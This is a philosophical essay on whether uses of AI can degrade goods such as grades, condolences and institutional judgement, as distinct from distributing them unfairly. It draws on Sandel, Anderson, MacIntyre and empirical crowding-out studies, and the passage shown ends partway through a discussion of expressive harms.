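# Degrading a good and distributing it unfairly: two separate grounds for restricting uses of AI

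## Three different reasons for objecting to an AI use

People who object to the same use of artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about what is wrong with it. Suppose a school buys AI software to mark its students' essays. A parent complains that the software marks down children who learned English late. A teacher complains that nobody reads the essays any more, and that having a reader was much of the point of writing them. The school's bursar complains that students learn less and that the software costs more than it saves. All three might oppose the software, but they would want different things from the school.

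A practice is a shared activity with its own purposes and standards, such as teaching, voting or painting. A good is something of value that a practice provides, such as a fair grade, friendship, medical care or self-government. The teacher is making a corruption objection, which holds that a use of AI degrades the good itself. (Corruption here does not mean bribery.) On this view, the grade students get is a poorer thing than it used to be, however evenly the school hands grades out. The parent is making a fairness objection, which holds that a use distributes a good or its burdens unjustly. Fairness also covers complaints about choices people made under unjust conditions, as when a family accepts the software because the only school it can afford offers nothing else. The bursar is making a consequentialist objection, which holds that a use does more harm than good once all its effects are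 counted.

### Coercion and corruption

The distinction between fairness and corruption comes from the philosophy of markets. In *What Money Can't Buy*, his Tanner Lectures at Oxford, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (1998) asked whether there are things that money should not buy. He thought that people who say yes tend to conflate two arguments, which he called the argument from coercion and the argument from corruption.

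His simplest example is a peasant who sells a kidney to feed a starving family. According to the argument from coercion, the sale is wrong because poverty forced the peasant into it, so the peasant's agreement was not really voluntary. That argument does not apply to the same sale between people who are comfortably off. The argument from corruption is that selling parts of the body degrades the body. If that is true, the sale is wrong for rich and poor alike.

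Each argument rests on a different ideal. The coercion argument rests on consent given under fair background conditions. The corruption argument rests on the worth of the particular good and a claim about how people ought to value it. Sandel calls these ways of valuing "modes of valuation", such as loving a child, respecting a colleague or putting a price on a car. Which of these attitudes fits a thing is a separate question from how much the thing is worth.

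Both arguments have been made against the American volunteer army, in which soldiers serve for pay. Sandel points out that African Americans made up 30 percent of the army troops sent to the Gulf War, almost three times their share of the population, and that children of the richest 15 percent enlisted at a fifth of the national rate. Those figures suggest that some recruits signed up because they had no better option. A more equal society could answer that objection and still pay its soldiers. But greater equality would not satisfy someone who believes, with Rousseau, that citizens owe their country service in person and should not be able to buy and sell the duty.

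To show that corruption does not reduce to coercion, Sandel asks whether any objection would remain if the background conditions were fair. He does not argue that coercion also fails to reduce to corruption, but fruit-picking is an example. A hungry labourer who picks fruit for very low pay has a complaint about fairness, yet nobody thinks that paying someone to pick fruit degrades the activity.

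Sandel also makes a stronger claim, that corruption is the more fundamental of the two objections. He supports it largely by comparing commercial surrogacy with a case of baby-selling. Thomas Hicks, a country doctor in Georgia, secretly sold some 200 babies between 1951 and 1965. Unmarried women came to his clinic already pregnant, and he persuaded some of them to carry the child to term. Commercial surrogacy brokers advertise for women who will conceive a child, bear it and give it up, typically for $10,000 at the time of the lectures. The surrogate chooses deliberately and signs a contract, and Sandel thinks this is what makes surrogacy worse than some baby-selling, because the money brings the pregnancy about. If he is right, consent cannot be all that matters. But the comparison will persuade only people who already sense something wrong in pregnancy for pay, and a single contested case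 is weak support for a general ranking. The two objections can be independent even if neither is more fundamental.

The argument from corruption is harder to make, as Sandel admits. Every argument from coercion works by identifying the pressure behind an apparent choice, but an argument from corruption has to be made separately for each good, because whatever degrades parenthood may not degrade military service. The critic also has to say what the good is for. If the critic relies on prevailing custom, the argument can't be used to criticise custom, since a society that sells everything will regard every sale as fitting. If the critic appeals instead to the essential nature of the practice, they must make the demanding assumption that nature fixes the purposes of social practices.

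Sandel reasons by analogy and lets the starting intuitions change along the way. Defenders of surrogacy compare it with selling sperm, which most people tolerate. Sandel uses the same comparison in the other direction, moving from doubts about surrogacy to doubts about selling sperm. This method is reasonable, but two people who start with different intuitions may still reach different conclusions.

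### The sale of university places

In a later essay for Boston Review, Sandel kept the name "corruption" and renamed the other objection "fairness". He still explains fairness in terms of consent, and he reuses the example of the peasant selling a kidney. But the old name would not have fitted one of the essay's main examples, the sale of places at elite universities.

He contrasts a Nobel prize with a university place. If the Nobel committee auctioned off a prize each year, the buyer would not get the honour, because the sale would destroy it. But a university that awards most of its places on merit can sell a few to wealthy families, and the buyers will still get a prestigious degree as long as everyone involved is discreet. Admissions depend on grades, test scores, athletic ability, geography and family ties, so outsiders can rarely tell why a given applicant got in.

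The fairness objection is that the sale wrongs applicants who, as Sandel puts it, "lacked the good judgment to be born to affluent parents". A university education creates opportunities, and selling it helps rich families pass on their advantages. The donor and the university both agree willingly, so neither is coerced, and the people with a grievance are outside the bargain. "Fairness" is therefore a broader term than "coercion", because it covers how a good is distributed as well as the conditions under which people agree to things.

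The corruption objection concerns the integrity of the institution. Universities prepare students for well-paid jobs, but Sandel argues that they also stand for ideals such as the pursuit of truth, scholarly excellence and the cultivation of civic virtue. Letting fundraising considerations determine who is admitted can distort those ideals. People make the same objection when they accuse an institution of "selling out."

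Defenders of the practice reply that private universities depend on such gifts, and that the money pays for scholarships. This partly answers the fairness objection. If admitting one donor's undistinguished son pays for ten students who could not otherwise have come, poor applicants as a group may gain, though the applicant who lost her place to him does not. The reply does not answer the corruption objection, and may even strengthen it, because its defenders concede that the university will set aside its academic judgement for a large enough sum.

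The two objections also call for different remedies. Sandel does not take the example this far, but this follows from his definitions. If all families had equal wealth, no applicant's parents could outbid another's, and the complaint about rich and poor would no longer apply. But the university would still be corrupting admissions by selling places it ought to award. If the university instead kept its fundraisers out of the admissions office and admitted students on academic merit alone, it would end the corruption. The unfairness would remain and might grow, because children whose parents paid for tutors and good schools would still get better test scores, and if donations dried up there would be less scholarship money for everyone else.

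A consequentialist would instead ask how much money the sales raise, how the weaker students get on, and what happens to the scholarship holders. If the answers changed, a consequentialist could favour selling places one year and oppose it the next. Neither of Sandel's objections depends on the answers in that way.

### From money to AI

Sandel's argument was about what happens to a good when people price and trade it. People can use a free chatbot without pricing or trading anything, and they bought and sold services for centuries without AI. His conclusions therefore do not automatically apply to AI, and anyone who wants to apply them has to show which parts of his argument depended on payment.

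Sandel's *Boston Review* essay describes a website that sells custom wedding speeches for $149. He imagines a best man whose purchased speech moves the bride and groom to tears, and who is later found out. Sandel thinks the toast would then mean less to most people. They might object that the best man paid for the speech, that he did not write it, or that he let the couple believe he had. The last two objections would remain if he had got the speech from a free AI program, or if a cousin had written it as a favour. The trouble comes from the expectation that a wedding toast is the friend's own, so it can arise without either money or AI.

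Part of the corruption objection does carry over in this case. Whether a grade, a painting or a diagnosis also has to come from a particular person, or from a person at all, is a separate question for each. The general questions are whether an AI use can degrade a good even when the use is fair and does more good than harm, and, if it can, whether a government or a company may restrict the use for that reason. Sandel warned in 1998 that showing a sale to be wrong does not by itself show that the law should forbid it, and the same applies to uses of AI.

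Sandel has spoken about AI several times, mostly in talks and interviews. In the Harvard Gazette's *Great promise but potential for peril* (2020), he named privacy, bias and the role of human judgment as the main concerns. He thought the last was the hardest, and asked whether machines can outthink us or whether some elements of human judgment are "indispensable in deciding some of the most important things in life". He offered these as alternatives, but both could be true. A machine might reason better than any judge, and a defendant might still have grounds for wanting a human to pass sentence.

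The Harvard Gazette's *Will tech change what it means to be human?* (2024) describes a public discussion in which Sandel applied his old test to a new case. In a video clip, the actor Michael B. Jordan objected to using AI to bring back dead film stars such as Sidney Poitier, because Poitier had not chosen it. Sandel asked what Jordan would think if Poitier had consented. Jordan said he would still find it troubling and, after some hesitation, attributed this to a missing "feeling of authenticity". As in the kidney case, Sandel assumed consent to see what objection remained. The remaining objection could be about fairness rather than corruption, since Poitier's consent would do nothing for living actors who lose parts to a dead one.

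Sandel's more recent remarks have dealt mainly with work. *Is AI Productivity Worth Our Humanity?* (Center for Humane Technology 2025) is a podcast interview about the promise that automation will bring abundance. According to the Center's summary, Sandel argues that this abundance could deepen inequality and leave society hollow, and that more than economics is at stake when people lose their role as workers. He returned to the theme in March 2026 in a conversation with the economist Daron Acemoglu, *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market* (Sandel and Acemoglu 2026). They discuss the contrast between distributive justice, which concerns income and wealth, and contributive justice, which concerns the recognition people receive for what they contribute. Acemoglu said that a basic income would not necessarily restore contributive justice to people who had lost their jobs to AI. Sandel said that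 the direction of technology is open to choice, and that citizens should take back from venture capitalists "the power to decide what technology is for".

Sandel calls recognition a matter of justice, but he thinks a fairer distribution of money could fail to restore it, so recognition doesn't fit neatly under either fairness or corruption. None of these remarks is an argument that AI degrades a particular good, and by Sandel's own standard that argument has to be made case by case.

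The right remedy depends on which objection people are making. In the school with marking software, a regulator could require the program to treat late learners of English the same as everyone else. If the vendor complied, the parent would have no complaint left, but the teacher's objection would remain. A rule that a teacher must read every essay would satisfy the teacher. It would not help pupils at a school where each teacher has forty essays to read while teachers at the school across town have fifteen, and those pupils might have been better off with the software.

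An objection stated on the wrong ground can also be answered without addressing the real concern. When Sandel was a student at Oxford in the 1970s, the women's colleges had rules against overnight male guests. The older fellows of St Anne's College opposed relaxing the rules on moral grounds but were embarrassed to say so. They argued instead that the men would add to the college's costs by using up hot water and wearing out the mattresses. The reformers answered that argument with a compromise that allowed each woman up to three guests a week if each guest paid fifty pence a night. Before long the college had dropped both the rules and the fee. Sandel uses the story to cast doubt on the idea that every value can be translated into a single measure without loss, though he does not think anyone can prove or refute that idea in general. Critics of AI can run into the same problem as the fellows.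 A teacher who minds that nobody reads the essays, but tells the school board only that the software makes mistakes, will have no argument left once the software stops making them.

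## How a use can degrade the good itself

A teacher who wants to tell the school board that marking software degrades the grade has to explain what was good about the old grade, apart from its accuracy, and how the software takes that away. Philosophers who think some sales corrupt the thing sold face the same task, and she can borrow from their answers.

### Valuing things in the right way

Sandel opened his Oxford lectures with a story about the historian Christopher Hill. When Hill was a young tutor, a wealthy student left him a five-pound tip at the end of term. Sandel assumes that Hill took the money as an indignity. Adam Smith would not have, since he thought universities should pay teachers according to how many students their classes attracted. Even if Hill and Smith had agreed on how much good teaching is worth, they would have disagreed about whether a cash payment is a fitting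 way to value it.

This difference between how people value a good and how much they value it is central to the theory of Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher on whom Sandel draws. Someone who would happily sell his grandmother's wedding ring at the market price is right about the price, but he has missed why the family kept the ring.

Anderson's best-known example is paid surrogacy. The contract requires the pregnant woman to repress whatever love she comes to feel for the child. Anderson thinks that pregnancy, as a social practice, rightly aims at an emotional bond between mother and child. The contract diverts the woman's labour from that aim, so Anderson calls it "alienated labor". The payment matters because it buys the repression. An unpaid agreement with the same term would raise much the same worry, which suggests that the argument could apply where no money changes hands.

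Anderson's theory is about attitudes, while Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) is about activities and what people can get only by taking part in them. MacIntyre imagines an adult teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who would rather have sweets. The adult offers sweets for playing and extra sweets for winning. A child who plays only for the sweets has every reason to cheat, but the adult hopes that the child will come to care about the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess calls for. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to chess, because people can get them only by playing chess or a very similar game. Sweets, money and fame are external goods, which a player can win at chess but can also get in other ways.

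A player who secretly follows a computer's moves in a tournament may collect prize money and rating points, but he gets none of the internal goods because he did none of the thinking. His opponent doesn't get the contest she thought she was having. This use degrades the game because the program takes over the thinking that the game is for. The same program improves the game when it helps players think, for example by helping them go over lost games and play better next time.

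### A friend, a toast and a kidney

In his Boston Review essay, Sandel compares goods by how much of their value survives a sale. A lonely person can hire people to collect the mail and listen to his troubles, and for a time a website rented out good-looking Facebook friends at 99 cents a month each. But he still has no friends, because paying for a friendship dissolves it. Buying a Nobel Prize fails in the same way. A bought wedding toast keeps some of its value, but it may work only while the couple don't know where it came from, which Sandel takes as a reason to suspect that it is a corrupt version of the real thing. A bought kidney works as well as a donated one if it is a good match.

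Gifts are similar to the toast. The economist Joel Waldfogel estimated that holiday gift-giving destroys about 20 percent of the value of what people spend, because givers choose less well than recipients would for themselves. He concluded that cash is usually better. Sandel replies that friendship consists partly of attentiveness, generosity and thoughtfulness, and that a friend who always gives cash leaves these out.

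That reply also explains why Sandel's examples differ. The more a good consists of its provider's attitudes, the less of it a buyer can get. Friendship consists of such attitudes, while a toast also includes words, which a stranger can supply. A buyer can get the full benefit of a kidney, because it filters blood regardless of how the donor felt.

AI uses can be sorted in the same way. A program that translates a washing machine manual gives the owner everything they need from a manual. A condolence letter written by a program still contains kind words, but the bereaved person probably also wanted somebody to have thought about her.

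How wrong it is to sell a good is a separate question from how much of the good survives the sale. Nobody needs a law against buying friends, because it can't be done. People argue most fiercely about selling kidneys, which work just as well after they are sold. Critics of kidney sales can't say that the sale spoils the kidney, so they have to argue that it treats the human body in the wrong way, even though the patient recovers. Critics of AI will face the same problem more often as the technology improves, because once a program's work is as good as a person's, they can no longer object to its quality and have to say what else is missing.

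### Damage in the act and damage afterwards

The law professor I. Glenn Cohen, in *What’s Wrong with Selling Organs (and a Taxonomy of Taboo Trade/Commodification Objections)*, divides the corruption objection into an intrinsic and a consequentialist version. Intrinsic corruption is valuing a good in a way that doesn't fit it. The wrong is complete at purchase, even if the sale stays secret and nobody's attitude changes. Consequentialist corruption is a later change in attitudes, as when a market in organs leads people to see one another as objects with prices. This change may not happen, so anyone who alleges it needs evidence.

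Suppose a man has a program write to a bereaved friend and signs the letter without reading it. She takes comfort from it and never finds out. A critic who alleges intrinsic corruption says that she received only something that looked like condolences. Her comfort does not refute this, just as enjoying a forged painting does not make it genuine. But the critic has to show that a friend's thought is part of what condolence is. If the thought is merely what usually produces a comforting letter, nothing is lost when a program produces the letter instead.

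A critic who alleges consequentialist corruption says that if enough people do what this man did, letters of condolence will stop comforting anyone, or people will lose the habit of thinking about grieving friends. To prove this, the critic has to show that attitudes changed and that AI changed them. The critic also has to defend a view about how people ought to value condolences, which the intrinsic critic was struggling to do, because a survey showing that people care less about letters than they used to can't establish that they are wrong to care less.

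Cohen separates both versions from crowding out, in which payment discourages people from giving freely. A market in organs might reduce the number donated, and even the total number if sales failed to make up for lost donations. It might also lower the quality of the organs. These are claims about supply, and they could be true even if no one's view of the body changed. Some people use "crowding out" to mean that a market leaves less room for altruism, which Cohen counts as consequentialist corruption. He notes that a sceptic might doubt whether the altruism was worth protecting, because relatives can put heavy pressure on an unpaid donor, whose choice may then be less free than a seller's.

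### Custom, nature and reflection

All of this assumes that some ways of valuing a good are proper and others are not. Sandel admits that this raises a dilemma about where the standard comes from. If it comes from custom, it cannot be used to criticize custom. The alternative is to derive it from the supposed nature of the practice.

The philosopher Thomas Wells (2014), in *Review of Michael Sandel’s What money can’t buy*, thinks that Sandel's objections rest only on custom. Sandel accepts life insurance, which was morally controversial in the nineteenth century, but objects when employers take out and trade policies on their staff. He accepts advertisements around a baseball stadium, which were there when he was a boy, but not on the bases. Wells concludes that Sandel's method can show that a practice breaks convention, but not whether that matters. Politicians pay people to write their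 speeches, and hardly anyone minds. Wells asks why buying a wedding toast should be different, and whether people will still feel that it is in ten or twenty years. More than ten years have passed since he wrote this, and chatbots can now write wedding toasts for free.

Sandel's solution is to let cases and principles correct each other. One of his cases is that of Cecil Jacobson, a Virginia infertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm and fathered at least fifteen of his patients' children. The columnist Ellen Goodman thought the outcry was partly about the deception and partly about a growing unease at separating sperm from fatherhood. She expected people to have second thoughts about sperm donation in general. If she was right, reflecting on one scandal led people to question a practice that custom had accepted, so custom cannot be the only source of the standard. The example is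 not very strong, though, because the deception alone would explain the outcry.

Sandel also reasons in the other direction, from an account of the good to particular cases. In the republican tradition, to be free is to share in governing oneself, and citizens need certain virtues to do it well. Sandel applies this idea to the ways of raising an army. In the American Civil War, the Union allowed drafted men to hire substitutes, and later to pay a flat fee of $300 instead of serving, about a year's wages for a labourer. Someone who reasons as a market economist will prefer this system to a plain draft, because it gives people more choice, and will prefer a paid volunteer army to both. Someone who believes that citizens owe their country service has reason to reverse the order. Anyone who dislikes the Civil War system but approves of the volunteer army has to explain how the two differ. One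 difference is that taxpayers as a whole pay for a volunteer army, whereas a drafted man had to pay for his own substitute. But that difference concerns fairness, and doesn't show that paying other people to fight is compatible with good citizenship.

This kind of reflection can do more than Wells allows. In his comparison between speeches and toasts, it shows that the distinction depends on what each speech is for rather than on when the listener grew up. Voters listen to a politician's speech mainly to learn what she will do, and they can hold her to it whoever wrote the words. A best man is supposed to say what he remembers and feels about the groom, which a stranger cannot know. If the politician gave a eulogy for her oldest friend and people learned that her staff had written it, they might well mind, although they accept speechwriters for everything else.

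Wells's more serious worry is that people also use the language of corruption to exclude others, as when they say that gay marriage corrupts marriage. One reply is to ask what marriage does for those who enter it. If the answer is love, commitment and mutual care, same-sex couples can have all of these. But an opponent who thinks marriage exists for procreation will not accept that answer, and reflection may not change his mind. Arguments that a use of AI corrupts a good have the same limit. They can show people what follows from their own idea of the good, sometimes to their surprise, but they have much less force against people who never shared that idea.

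### Missing attention

A critic who thinks a free chatbot degrades a good cannot blame money, but might blame the loss of the effort people used to put in. The economist Gregory Mankiw explains gifts as signals. A man knows how much he loves his girlfriend and she does not, so he shows her by taking the trouble to choose a good present. In his Boston Review essay, Sandel calls this a "strangely wooden" way to think about love. He argues that if love were private information, cash would convey it just as well, and more cash would convey more love. Sandel thinks that choosing a gift with care is a way of loving someone, and that Mankiw mistakes it for mere evidence of love.

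Mankiw and Sandel would therefore object to a birthday message written by a program for different reasons. If Mankiw is right that the message is a signal, it reveals nothing about the sender's affection, because anyone could have produced it in seconds. The sender could make up for this by proving their affection in another way, such as driving for three hours to be at the party. If Sandel is right, something is missing even when the recipient needs no proof. A wife who is entirely sure of her husband's love may still be sorry to learn that he did not write her anniversary card himself, which is hard to explain if the card is only a signal.

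Effort for its own sake is not what she misses, since the card would be no better if he had written it with a blunt pencil. She misses his attention. A man who spends an evening rejecting a chatbot's drafts until one of them sounds like his friend has given the friend a good deal of attention. A man who copies out a verse from a shop's greeting card may have given none. Someone with dyslexia, or someone writing in a second language, might use a program to say exactly what he means. The objection from missing attention applies to uses of AI that replace it, and does not apply to uses that help a person express it. (Whether the message an act sends can make the act wrong is a further question.)

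Some evidence suggests that people judge senders by the AI text they send. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop" from colleagues, meaning AI output that makes no sense or creates more work than it saves. Of these workers, 54 percent came to see the sender as less creative, 50 percent as less capable and 42 percent as less trustworthy. But workslop is bad by definition, so they might have thought just as poorly of a colleague who wrote the same text by hand.

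To isolate the effect of AI, a researcher would have to show everyone the same well-written message and change only what they are told about how it was written. Some people would hear that a friend wrote it alone, others that a cousin helped, and others that a program helped, with or without the friend admitting it. If the cousin's help lowered people's opinion as much as the program's, AI would not be the cause. Repeating the experiment every few years would also show whether the intuition lasts, which Wells wanted to know. Neither result would show whether people are right to mind.

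### Nobody who judges or answers

AI may also degrade a good by removing a person whose judgement was part of it. Sandel gives the example of a bookshop's front table, where books used to be placed because somebody in the shop thought them worth reading. By 1998, publishers were paying the big American chains tens of thousands of dollars to put their titles there. A customer might still find a good book on the table, but its place there was no longer a recommendation. If a program chose the books instead, the shop would take no payment, but still nobody would have read them and thought the customer might like them.

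Hartzog and Silbey make a much broader argument of this kind. They define an institution as the shared norms and values that govern a field such as medicine or education, and they argue that AI damages institutions by eroding expertise, cutting decision-making short, and isolating people. In one of their examples, an insurer uses a program to decide which medical bills to pay. The patient learns that her costs have gone up but not whether there was a good reason. Somebody made a moral choice about whose treatment to cover, but that choice is hidden in the program's design, where neither the patient nor the insurer's staff can challenge it.

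They also mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a false alarm. They think institutions need people who can refuse, and that a program with nothing to lose cannot take their place. But Petrov's refusal was valuable mainly because the warning system was wrong. A more reliable system would have made his courage unnecessary. The patient's complaint is different, because even if the program never made a mistake, she could still want reasons and a person who will answer for them.

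The insurer could meet that complaint without giving up the program. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, whose work Hartzog and Silbey discuss, propose that bureaucracies keep clear human lines of accountability, make sure that staff can check the systems they use, and keep AI out of places where it would damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy. They call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink". Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save time and money will not keep to such rules for long. They may be right, but that prediction would need evidence from organisations that have tried. An ethics sink can also exist without AI, as when a clerk can only repeat the policy.

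The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, warmly praised Hartzog and Silbey's paper but wished its title said "Generative AI" instead of "AI", since their criticism fits current approaches and not every possible one. Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, asked what they were comparing AI with, since the alternative to a chatbot for someone who cannot afford a lawyer is no help at all. Paul Horwitz, who discusses Perlman's reply in a review for Jotwell, thinks it somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about institutions as social processes and not only about what they produce. But he also observes that people were losing their commitment to institutions well before AI, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house that is already burning.

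Perlman's question deserves more weight than Horwitz gives it. If a court or a university already gives people no reasons and no one to appeal to, AI cannot take these away. Hartzog and Silbey argue mainly from how AI systems work and how institutions ought to work, which is not enough to support their claim that AI is a "death sentence". Parts of their case also depend on limits that technology can overcome, such as their claim that AI systems rarely produce original ideas, which is already out of date. The patient who wants someone to answer for the decision has a better argument, because progress in AI will not weaken that argument.

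The people who used to do the judging may also lose something. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues by exercising them. A person becomes generous by deciding over and over how much to give, to whom, and what she can afford after her other obligations. If a program manages her donations, the money may go to better causes, but she gets no practice. This worry would remain even if the program were perfectly fair, and it also applies to the many small decisions about hiring, lending and punishment that people make at work.

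Rules can have the same effect without any computer, as when sentencing guidelines left Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, with very little judging to do. She once gave an armed robber eleven months instead of the two-year minimum. He had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family, and held up a taxi driver with a toy gun. She let him work by day so that he could support them. After the prosecution appealed, she had to impose the minimum sentence, and she then resigned.

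The claim that AI will weaken people's judgement is about consequences, so it needs evidence, and there is still little evidence for it. Hartzog and Silbey cite a 2025 survey in which people who used generative AI at work reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Even if they did put less effort into those tasks, they may have put it into something harder instead, and the survey does not show that they became worse at thinking.

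Economists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about altruism. Kenneth Arrow wanted to rely on markets where possible so as not to "use up recklessly" a scarce supply of it. In his Boston Review essay, Sandel answers that love and public spirit grow with use, and that a couple who asked little of each other to save their love for emergencies would not do very well. If judgement is scarce in the way Arrow thought altruism was, people who hand small decisions to a program will have more of it left for large ones, but if it grows with use, they will be out of practice when they face the large ones.

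### A target instead of a standard

AI could also degrade a practice by replacing its standard with something easier to measure. The bookseller's standard was whether a book was worth reading. A program that arranges the front table needs a measurable target, and the obvious one is sales. At first the two standards may favor the same books, since good books often sell. But people buy what they have already heard of, so the program eventually fills the table with familiar names. If the owner also judges the table by its sales, she has no reason to object, and the practice is degraded once nobody in the shop asks whether the books are good.

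MacIntyre thought that practices always face this danger. Chess needs clubs and medicine needs hospitals, and these organisations must concern themselves with money and status to survive. The people who run them are always tempted to put these external goods first. AI gives them a powerful new way to pursue whatever they can count. Hartzog and Silbey complain that AI speeds up the reduction of human experience to what can be quantified, but they do not develop the point.

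A measurable target need not drive out the standard, however. Sandel dislikes a scheme in which schools pay children two dollars for each book they read. Wells sees nothing wrong with it in itself, because adults have always used rewards to start good habits, as when they promise dessert to a child who eats her vegetables. MacIntyre's chess teacher does the same with sweets. Similarly, a bookseller can look at a sales forecast and still put out a novel that she loves and expects to lose money on. Wells does worry that managers and politicians may come to rely on incentives alone. A critic who says that the target has taken over has to show that people in the practice have stopped using their own standard. This can happen without AI, as it has with school league tables and bestseller lists.

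### Do incentives displace motives?

The usual evidence that one way of valuing something can drive out another comes from studies of money. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village of 2,100 people that the authorities were considering as a nuclear waste site. They asked whether residents would accept the waste if parliament chose their village, and 51 percent said yes. When the economists added a yearly payment for each resident to the proposal, support fell to 25 percent. Larger offers, up to $8,700 a year, made no difference. In his Boston Review essay, Sandel reports that 83 percent of those who rejected the payment said they could not be bribed. He concludes that the money crowded out their sense of civic duty.

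The property lawyer Stephen Clowney (2020), in *Does Commodification Corrupt?*, doubts this. The offer of money may have made residents think the site was more dangerous than they had thought. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered and rejected this explanation because residents saw no link between larger payments and greater risk. Clowney answers that the first offer alone could have alarmed them. Residents may also have wanted to look public-spirited to an interviewer in their home. In actual referendums, voters in the canton rejected the site in 1995, 2002 and 2011, the last time by four to one. Before the 1995 vote, the waste company had offered the village money, and support was strongest there.

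The referendums are evidence against the idea that payment destroys support, though they do not prove that the money helped, since the villagers may have had other reasons to vote as they did. The survey is also questionable evidence of corruption, even if the answers were sincere, because people who refuse a payment on the grounds that they cannot be bribed still have their sense of civic duty. The offer may have made them less willing to take the waste, but their answers suggest that it did not change their values.

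Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents often collected their children late. Some centres introduced a fine of about $3.50 for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The share of late parents nearly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Many scholars, including Sandel, say that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

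Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a simpler explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that the penalty was three or four dollars. They could not unlearn this, which explains why lateness continued after the fine ended. When Clowney wrote to the two economists in 2017, both said they preferred this explanation. Telling parents at one centre that there was no serious penalty for lateness, without charging them, would have helped to show which explanation was right.

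The oldest of these studies is Richard Titmuss's *The Gift Relationship*, from about 1970, which compared Britain, where all blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where some were paid. Titmuss found more shortages, waste and contaminated blood in the American system, and he argued that commerce represses altruism. Arrow objected that the countries differed in many other ways, and American hospitals may have begun to pay because too few people donated without pay. More recently, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim analysed more than 14,000 American blood drives. Advertising a $5 gift card brought in 5.5 extra donors on average, and a $15 card brought in 14.2, with no detectable fall in the quality of the blood. This counts heavily against Titmuss's claim about supply, although the researchers offered gift cards rather than cash.

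Clowney also argues that even a clear result in these studies would be evidence of crowding out, not necessarily of corruption. If a government began to pay Sunday school teachers, some might resign because they had wanted to volunteer, which would be crowding out. It would be corruption if people came to think less of religious teaching. The studies mostly counted what people did or said they would do, so what people thought of the good has to be inferred.

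In 2015, Clowney interviewed twenty experienced art appraisers, who price paintings, silver, photographs and antiques for a living. If pricing corrupts, it should have dulled their love of art. None said it had, and a majority said the work had increased their admiration. A few could not stop pricing art. One said that whenever she saw a certain landscape in a museum, she thought about how much the buyer had overpaid. Some had also become snobbish about cheaper work, which Clowney attributes to better taste.

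He then interviewed ten male escorts, paying them $100 each. All said they still enjoyed sex and intimacy in their private lives, and most said the work had made them more confident or more attentive. One admitted that when he had sex in his spare time, part of him always wished he were being paid.

Clowney acknowledges weaknesses in his sample. He did not interview appraisers who had left the work, and those who stay probably love art more than most. The escorts averaged only two and a half years' experience, and he concedes that women would likely have given different answers. Self-reports also cannot settle the matter, since people whose feelings have dulled may not notice. His interviews weaken the claim that markets always corrupt the people who work in them. They provide less evidence about the effect on everyone else, and none about intrinsic corruption, which does not depend on how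 anyone feels afterwards.

For critics of AI, the most useful part of Clowney's research is his explanation of why the appraisers kept their love of art. To price a painting by Mary Cassatt, an appraiser has to learn about her career, trace who has owned the picture, compare its brushwork and colour with her other paintings, and defend the figure in a written report. Suzanne Smeaton, who appraises antique frames, learned to tell original gilding from restoration by looking at a great many frames. After forty years, she thought a great frame enchanted her more easily because she knew more. The market did her no harm because the work made her look closely. An appraiser who took her prices from a program and signed the reports would be in the same market without having looked closely at the art.

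## Whether what a use expresses can make it wrong

A woman who learns that a computer program rejected her application for public housing may feel insulted by the attitude the housing office showed towards her, even if the decision was correct. Lawyers and philosophers call this an expressive harm, a wrong or injury that lies in the attitude an act or rule expresses, apart from its material effects. She complains on her own behalf, whereas someone who alleges intrinsic corruption complains that a good, such as condolence, is degraded.

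### Oddly shaped districts

The idea became prominent through a dispute in American election law. In Shaw v. Reno (1993), voters challenged a long, thin congressional district that North Carolina had drawn to give Black voters a majority. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the challenge go ahead. It held that a district could be so "bizarre" in shape that only race could explain it, and that a state that drew one would have to justify it under the Court's most demanding standard of review.

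It was hard to say whom such a district hurt. *The Unwelcome Judicial Obligation to Respect Politics in Racial Gerrymandering Remedies*, a later article in the Michigan Law Review, points out that each citizen's vote still counts as much as everyone else's, and that the district does not unfairly stop white voters from electing the representative they want. Pildes and Niemi (1993), in *Expressive Harms, "Bizarre Districts," and Voting Rights*, proposed that the harm was expressive. On their reading, a government must not redraw districts in a way that suggests that race overrode every other consideration. They also measured district shapes across the country to find which were most at risk under the ruling.

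If the harm lies in the impression, however, a state could sort voters by race into a tidy-looking district and harm nobody, even though its reasons would be the same. *Racial Gerrymanderings Questionable Revival* calls the original claim "shaky" and says that it rested on appearances alone. The claim helped to limit the Justice Department's efforts in the 1990s to make states create more districts with minority majorities. Some minority voters may therefore have lost real political power because of the impression a map gave other people. The courts later asked whether race had been the "predominant factor" in drawing a district, which depends on the state's reasons as well as its map.

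### Attitudes without messages

Seven years after Shaw, Richard Pildes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose argument against paid surrogacy also depended on attitudes, published a general theory in *Expressive Theories of Law*. They argue that a person suffers an expressive harm when others treat her according to principles that express a negative or inappropriate attitude towards her. If your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn, you have to look at the litter and pick it up, but you would have to do the same if the wind had knocked over their bin. The expressive harm is the neighbours' disregard for you.

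Expressing an attitude is different from communicating it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, though she hopes nobody notices. A legislature that denies Black citizens the vote expresses contempt for them, even if the lawmakers feel none and only want to please white voters. People are also not the final authority on what their own acts express. Teenagers who sound a car horn late at night may only mean to call a friend, but the act still expresses a lack of consideration for the neighbours.

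The theory judges an act together with the reason for it. A man who stays away from his mother in hospital so as not to infect her does nothing wrong, but if he stays away to spare himself unpleasantness, he is callous. His fault is treating the wish to avoid unpleasantness as a good enough reason not to see her. He could switch off the television for the same reason and do nothing wrong.

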